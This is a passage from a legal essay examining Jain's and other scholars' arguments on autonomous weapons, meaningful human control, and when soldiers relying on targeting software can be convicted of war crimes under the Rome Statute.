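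We also cannot assume that armies will learn from bad strikes. *I Plead Ignorance* (2026) argues that modern AI is so unpredictable and unintuitive that users of autonomous weapons have more opportunity to remain ignorant of the risks, even after an earlier strike has harmed civilians. An officer can say that he could not have predicted the next failure from the last one, and this may be true if nobody found out why the system failed. A reasonable commander who questions his tools would want to know why it failed before using it again.

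### Would software make the law more objective?

Tobias Vestner argues in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* that armed forces' use of AI makes the law of targeting, including the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, more mechanical and more objective. This could happen because a program cannot calculate whether harm is "excessive" until someone specifies which harms count, over what period and with what weight. After that, two officers who enter the same facts get the same answer, and a reviewer with access to the program can see which figure determined it.

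But if an army's program gives too little weight to civilian lives, every officer who uses it will err in the same direction. Jain's thesis suggests a further worry, though he did not apply it to software in his interviews. The military would set the program's weights to reflect its own preferences, and would probably keep them secret. If courts came to treat following the program as reasonable, individual commanders would lose discretion, but the army as a whole would gain it.

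Jain was less worried about legal change in his 2021 chapter. He wrote that new technology may spur changes in the law, and that disagreements about the military use of autonomous cyber capabilities are legitimate and necessary. He compared them with the early debates about drones, which he thought had led to a "slow and incomplete but discernible process of reconciliation" between drone strikes and IHL. By 2023 he was describing military necessity as a force that changes the law by eroding its protections. The history of drones could illustrate either view, since the strikes may have come to comply with the law, or lawyers may have stretched it to allow them.

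Martin (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality: The Need for Regulation*, thinks that scholars have paid too little attention to changing IHL. They have mostly asked whether autonomous weapons can comply with the existing rules, or whether a weapons treaty should restrict them. Jain is much less hopeful about new rules. In his 2023 interview with the Graduate Institute, he said that new rules cannot repair the law of targeting under its present approach, because concern for what armies find practicable will distort them too.

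This seems too pessimistic for at least some rules. States could, for example, require one another to disclose what their software counts as civilian harm and how they tested it. Armies would certainly try to weaken such a rule, but even a weak version would give outsiders some of the evidence they now lack, and so reduce the advantage that Jain says military practice has.

### What counts as human control

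Many states and campaigners want a rule requiring "meaningful human control", under which humans keep enough control over a weapon's use of force to judge that use and answer for it. Jain mentioned this only in passing in 2021, when he wrote of an "emerging consensus" that autonomous weapon systems require such control and called defensive uses of autonomous cyber capabilities the "singular exception".

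The practical reason for the exception is that an intrusion may succeed before anybody has read the warning. Margulies also wrote a chapter for the 2021 volume on proportionality and precautions in autonomous cyber operations, and its journal version has a title about balancing proportionality against "the need for speed". Suppose a defensive program disables the server an attack is coming from, and a hospital uses the same server. An officer can take the hospital into account only beforehand, by limiting what the program may affect.

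But cyber defence is probably not the only exception. A ship's Phalanx gun can fire at an incoming missile without an order for each shot. The crew switches the gun on and can switch it off, and if that is enough for meaningful human control, the requirement is fairly easy to meet. If it isn't, the Phalanx is another exception, which Jain doesn't list.

In a footnote, Jain adopted the definition of autonomy that Tim McFarland proposed in the same volume, and noted McFarland's view that autonomy is a form of control, not its absence. The people who write a program and set its limits do control what it does. Jain replied that this does not necessarily settle the responsibility of the soldier who uses the system. It does not settle proportionality either, because an engineer who set the weapon's limits two years ago did not know that a family would now be living beside the target.

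Jain's colleagues on the Geneva project developed the idea of meaningful human control further than he did. According to Gaeta and Bo, Guido Acquaviva wrote about it in the journal issue that contains Jain's 2023 article, while Bo's contribution to the issue stressed the ability to supervise an attack, intervene and stop it. Jain also co-hosted the project's podcast, which the Geneva Graduate Institute announced in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021). For the episode *Can humans exercise meaningful control over lethal autonomous weapons?*, his co-hosts Gaeta and Bo interviewed Ingvild Bode about what existing automated systems can teach. Bode had written a study of air defence systems with Tom Watts, titled "Meaning-less human control". The Patriot crew that shot down a British aircraft in 2003 illustrates the problem, since it could have overridden the system but trusted the screen.

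Jain cited, as evidence of an "emerging consensus", the 2019 report of a group of government experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty. The report's guiding principles support a weaker claim. States agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since accountability cannot pass to machines, and that human-machine interaction should ensure compliance with IHL. The principles do not contain the phrase "meaningful human control", and under them the extent of the interaction depends on factors such as the operational context.

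Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, likewise call it undisputed that humans must retain responsibility. But a state can accept responsibility for a weapon that nobody can control after launch. *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI* (2025), a policy note from the Dutch research institute HCSS, reports that states in the CCW group have examined the phrase itself critically. Jain was therefore right that states agreed on a human role, but he overstated their agreement on control.

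States have since come closer to using the same terms. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239 on military AI, which, as Khachatryan describes it, calls for safeguards to keep human judgment and control central to military decisions. The resolution is not binding and did not come from the CCW talks, where the expert group has worked on draft text that would require human judgment and control appropriate to the context. The group's mandate was to draft elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding, and to report to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for November 2026.

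Even if states agreed to negotiate a binding treaty, they would still have to decide how much human control it should require. Control "appropriate to the context" could mean that a human must judge each attack, or that a commander may approve a class of attacks for the next six hours. The difference may hardly matter for a gun that fires at missiles over open sea, where no civilians are at risk. It matters a great deal in a town, because a commander who approved the attacks at noon cannot have taken into account civilians who arrived at three.

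## When does a soldier who relies on a machine commit a war crime?

A targeting program marks a car as an enemy military vehicle. The operator has seen the program make mistakes and is not sure it is right this time, but approves the strike, and the car turns out to be civilian. The army may have broken international humanitarian law. To convict the operator, a court also needs proof of a guilty state of mind.

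The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the ICC, normally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction. ICC judges have interpreted the crime of attacking civilians as deliberately launching an attack on a target the accused knows to be civilian, whether or not anyone dies.

Jain's 2021 chapter considers when soldiers who use autonomous systems are culpable. A soldier who knows that the system will attack civilians, and intends it to, can be guilty like any other attacker, while a soldier with no reason to doubt the system is not culpable. The operator in the example is a harder case because he has what Jain calls "reason short of certainty" to doubt it. He may have been negligent, been reckless (indifferent to the risk), or acted with dolus eventualis (accepted the risk). None of these amounts to intent and knowledge, so no human has the mental state that the crime requires, even though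 civilians are dead. Lawyers call this the responsibility gap.

If the soldier deploys a weapon that picks its own targets, he may not even count as having carried out the attack. The ICC's judges have defined directing an attack as selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack, and Jain notes that this definition might not cover someone who only released the weapon. Gaeta argues that an autonomous weapon is a tool and that its user always performs the criminal act, even if a malfunction sends the weapon to the wrong target. Marta Bo later cited Gaeta's article as showing that the point is unclear, though Gaeta herself reaches a firm conclusion. If Gaeta is right, the main obstacle to convicting the soldier is his state of mind.

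In cyber operations, prosecutors also have to identify who launched the attack. Jain thinks this is less of a barrier than it seems, because courts apply the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt quite flexibly. He cites research in which juries often convicted when they thought the probability of guilt was only 50 to 75 per cent. He also cites Nancy Combs, who reviewed trial transcripts from the tribunals for Rwanda, Sierra Leone and East Timor and found serious weaknesses in the evidence behind convictions. He does not recommend such practices, and Combs's findings are at least as good a reason to doubt those convictions as to expect courts to convict in cyber cases.

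### What the soldier must have known

Defendants rarely confess to what they were thinking, so courts infer it from what they did. Jain gives the example of someone who stabs another person in the stomach. A reasonable person would recognise that this could be fatal. The court therefore assumes the attacker recognised it too, and from this assumes he intended to kill. The attacker can try to rebut both assumptions.

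Jain applies the same reasoning to the soldier. A court would look at what people knew about the system's performance and limits, what precautions the soldier took, and the circumstances in which he used it. Suppose the system had marked civilian cars as military in each of its last ten strikes on the same road, and the soldier had read the reports. A reasonable commander in his position must have known it would happen again, so the court could presume that the soldier knew and intended this.

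The ICC's Elements of Crimes is the clearest authority for this method, as it allows judges to infer intent and knowledge from the facts and circumstances. Jain also cites three judgments, which support him to different degrees.

The oldest is the Galić trial judgment. On 5 February 1994 a shell hit the open-air Markale market in Sarajevo. The judges examined the expert evidence at length and concluded, by a majority, that the shell came from territory held by Galić's corps and was aimed at the market. They said much less about the attackers' state of mind, noting that no military targets were nearby and finding that the attackers had made civilians the object of attack intentionally or recklessly. The ICTY accepted recklessness for this crime, but the Rome Statute does not. Jain acknowledges in a footnote that the ICTY's case law is therefore technically irrelevant to the mental element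 at the ICC. He cites it because ICC judges have borrowed from it on questions of proof.

In 2014 the ICC convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. The judges wrote that intent to attack civilians may be inferred from factors such as the methods of the attack and the number and status of the victims. They also held that a person knows a consequence will follow when it is virtually certain, so that he finds it "nigh on impossible" to imagine that it will not.

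The 2019 judgment against Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese rebel commander, best supports Jain's argument. The judges wrote that the prosecution must establish that "a reasonable person could not have believed" that the person attacked was a fighter. This test concerns a reasonable person's beliefs, not the accused's. But although the judges required the prosecution to prove this, they did not say that proving it would be enough. They also had more direct evidence, because Ntaganda had ordered attacks with a phrase they understood as a call to attack the whole Lendu community, including civilians, though his lawyers disputed that reading. Jain concedes that courts have usually had specific evidence of this kind, but an operator who approves a bad target on a screen gives no such order.

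Jain distinguishes what a commander must have known from what he should have known. A commander who skipped a routine check should have known that the car was civilian, but he must have known it only if a reasonable commander in his position could not have failed to know. Some ICTY judgments, including Galić, used the "should have known" test, but Jain thinks the ICC requires "must have known". His method therefore covers only egregious cases. He expects these to be the ones that come before the ICC anyway, because the court concentrates on grave crimes, usually committed on a large scale. He suspects that the harder problem is bringing soldiers from technologically advanced states to trial at all.

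### The soldier who is 95 per cent sure

A soldier who is certain that a system will attack civilians, and intends it to, has intent. Jain asks whether the same is true of a soldier who is 99, 95 or 90 per cent sure. He thinks that denying this soldier has intent requires a "rigidly doctrinaire" idea of intent. In any case, a court that infers the soldier's state of mind from the circumstances cannot tell 100 per cent certainty from 95.

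Jain acknowledges that this method blurs intent with recklessness by moving the worst cases of recklessness and dolus eventualis into the category of intent. He replies that courts have long done this, that the accused can still rebut the inference, and that he is describing the practice without endorsing it. He also argues that the boundary between intent and recklessness was never sharp. English law, for example, treats some people who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if they knew it.

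A court can draw a line between 95 per cent and 40, even though Jain is right that nothing important changes between 99 and 100. Most soldiers who have doubts about a machine will be well below 95. The ICC's formal position is also stricter than Jain's example suggests. Coco cites a 2009 decision in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, another Congolese commander, which required something close to certainty and excluded dolus eventualis. A soldier who is 90 per cent sure can easily imagine being wrong, so he does not fit the Katanga judges' definition well.

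The comparison with a stabbing also makes the inference look easier than it is. Stabbing someone in the stomach has few innocent explanations, but approving a target that a machine proposed has an obvious one: the soldier believed the machine. The program's records may even support him. If his screen showed an 80 per cent probability that the car was military, a prosecutor can hardly argue that he was virtually certain it was civilian.

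Error rates can also help the prosecution. Suppose a weapon misidentifies its target in 5 per cent of attacks, and a commander releases it for 100 attacks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent. The commander is virtually certain that the weapon will make a mistake, though he can't say in which attack. A court would probably hesitate to call this intent, because every long bombing campaign makes some mistaken strikes just as certain. The case for intent would be stronger if he knew that the weapon mistook school buses for troop carriers and sent it to a district full of schools. Gaeta similarly writes that someone might have intent if he uses a weapon that has already struck unintended targets.

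### Honest trust in a faulty machine

Coco is more doubtful than Jain that courts could convict operators. Under the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excuses the accused if it means he lacked the required intent or knowledge. The mistake must be honest, but it need not be reasonable. A court may treat a very unreasonable mistake as evidence of dishonesty, but not as proof. It could therefore find that any reasonable commander would have known the car was civilian, and still acquit an operator who was watching several screens and trusted the program.

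Research on automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, makes this defence more believable. Coco concludes that this bias will usually rule out intent and knowledge. One proposed remedy is to count wilful blindness to signs of error as knowledge, but no ICC judgment had adopted it when he wrote in 2023. He adds that even if a court did adopt it, the operator might not have intended to attack civilians.

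Jain allows the accused to rebut the inference, so Coco's argument is compatible with his. But it reduces the number of soldiers his method would cover. The method would still cover an operator who doubts the program, but probably not one who never thought to question it. This result is uncomfortable because armies can produce unquestioning operators by training them badly.

Coco suggests that lawmakers consider a crime that requires only negligence, or even no guilty mind at all, and carries lower sentences. Some early studies found that people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their decisions, though other researchers dispute this. The threat of prosecution might also lead operators to distrust a machine even when it is right. Coco mentions the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, reportedly in part because its crew did not trust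 a correct computer assessment.

Heller argued in 2023 that much of this gap is nothing new. If a normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians, the soldier who fired it has committed no crime unless he suspected that it might fail. On this view, a responsibility gap for autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing one. Bo replies in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that the existing gap is not inevitable either. It persists partly because the law mainly punishes intended harm and partly because governments lack the will to deal with unintended harm. She predicts that the mental element will shift from direct intent towards knowledge and foreseeable risk, and the inferences Jain describes already go some way in that direction.

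Bo also worries that courts will blame the wrong people. She cites research on air accidents which found that pilots were still held responsible even as automated systems took over more of the flying. In a press report she quotes, a source said that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by a program called Lavender before authorising a bombing. Convicting one of those people would do little to hold accountable whoever decided that 20 seconds was enough.

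No court has yet had to choose between these views. According to Bo, by May 2025 nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI targeting system. The ICC's Appeals Chamber upheld Ntaganda's convictions in March 2021, so the judgment that best supports Jain's view still stands. Chatham House (2026) recommends more training for investigators and better facilities for storing and authenticating digital evidence, and reports that the ICC prosecutor has issued a policy on cyber operations. These steps may make it easier to identify attackers, but a prosecutor's policy cannot change the mental element of a crime.

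### The crime of disproportionate attack

Jain leaves it to others to extend his method to disproportionate attacks. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) of the Rome Statute makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm that is "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated. This is narrower than the proportionality rule in IHL, which covers harm that an attacker should expect and does not require the excess to be clear. Gaeta points out that the Statute lists this crime only for international armed conflicts. The ICC therefore cannot try it when a government bombs rebels on its own territory.

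Suppose a commander destroys a building to kill one sentry. His software predicted no civilian deaths, but an hour earlier his own drone had filmed forty people going in, and nobody had come out. Jain's method works well for this part of the case. A reasonable commander who had seen the film must have known that the people were inside, so a court could presume that this commander knew.

The prosecution must also prove that the soldier knew the harm would be clearly excessive. A footnote in the Elements of Crimes requires the accused to have made this value judgment himself, an exception to the court's general rule. Coco concludes that constructive knowledge is not enough for this crime. He adds that an operator who simply trusted the machine probably made no such judgment.

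Coco is right if "must have known" means that the court replaces the accused's judgment with a reasonable commander's. But a court can also treat the circumstances as evidence of what the accused really thought. If the commander watched the film twice and wrote "worth it" in the log, he evidently weighed those lives, and the footnote doesn't seem to prevent a court from finding that he did. Jain does not separate these two uses of the inference. He writes of replacing actual knowledge with constructive knowledge, but also lets the accused escape liability by showing that he did not in fact know. The distinction rarely matters for attacks on civilian targets, but it could decide a case about a disproportionate attack.

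Whether harm is excessive is also a matter of evaluation, not a fact like the number of people in a building. To say that the commander must have known the harm was excessive is to say that no reasonable commander could have thought otherwise, which is true only in extreme cases. The word "clearly" already limits the crime to such cases, so to this extent Jain's test fits the crime well.

The commander might have seen the forty people, weighed their lives, and sincerely judged that the harm was not excessive because he thought enemy civilians count for almost nothing. If the crime requires him to have thought the harm excessive, he would be acquitted because of his callousness. A court could avoid this by asking only whether he knew the facts and weighed them, and deciding for itself whether the harm was clearly excessive. That seems the better reading, but it needs to be tested at trial.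 In 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for senior Russian commanders over strikes on Ukraine's electricity network, and the alleged crimes included this one. The warrants do not settle the point, because a warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime.

The footnote also gives armies a bad incentive to hand more of the weighing to software, because doing so makes it harder to convict their officers of this crime. If a program classifies a strike as "proportionate" and the officer accepts this without thinking, he can say that he made no value judgment.

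### When no soldier is guilty

Many soldiers would still not be criminally liable under Jain's method, and he thinks punishing them would often be wrong. In his view, the mental element of a crime reflects a social and political decision about how much fault deserves punishment. If a soldier's fault falls short of that level, Jain would instead hold responsible the belligerent, meaning the state or armed group that the soldier fights for. The belligerent's responsibility is also easier to establish, because negligence is enough if it leads to an unreasonable error, the standard of proof is lower, and nobody has to identify the individual attacker. Jain expects most of these cases to result from poor training, flawed systems or an army's misreading of IHL.

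Jain's example is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which killed three people. The Americans had misidentified the building, and their procedures failed to catch the error. By his account, the committee that advised the ICTY prosecutor considered the strike a breach of the rule of distinction, but thought it inappropriate to hold the pilots or senior leaders criminally responsible for a systemic failure. The United States later paid the victims' families, but called the payment voluntary and accepted no legal liability.

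He applies the same reasoning to the drone debates, which led to few prosecutions. He thinks it would have been unfair to put individual soldiers on trial to settle a disagreement about how IHL applies to drones.

Gaeta and Jain (2021) had a broader objection to relying on trials. Their chapter, *Individualisation of IHL Rules Through Criminal Responsibility for War Crimes*, examines how individual prosecution affects the rules it enforces. *Understanding Individualization*, Welsh, Akande and Rodin's introduction to the same book, summarises the chapter's argument that prosecuting individuals brings short-term gains but takes attention away from repairing the system for holding states and armed groups responsible. This, they argue, may make IHL harder to enforce overall. In his own chapter, Jain adds that rules which cannot easily be turned into crimes receive less attention, and that lawyers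 often misinterpret IHL as a result.

The Lieber Institute's *The Shadow of Success* argues that lawyers have come to define what is permissible in battle by the demanding standards of criminal liability, which leaves more battlefield choices under fewer legal limits. This could happen with proportionality if lawyers started to treat only "clearly excessive" harm as unlawful. They would then be reading a limit on punishment into a rule that protects civilians.

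These are good reasons to pursue states as well as soldiers. But Jain tolerates reasonable mistakes, which leaves a second gap. If a well-tested program fails in a way nobody can explain, a careful operator has committed no crime and, on Jain's view, the state has not broken the rule of distinction either. Gaeta's stricter reading of that rule would close this gap.

Jain could reply that there is no gap because nobody did anything wrong, but the same could be said of Heller's soldier and the faulty missile, and people still worry about such cases because civilians have died and nobody has to answer for it. The size of the gap in practice depends on what a court can find out about the army's own failures. In the Belgrade case, the committee could point to particular failures in the targeting process because the Americans had explained how they chose the building. With a machine, a court would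 probably also need the army's test records and the program's logs.
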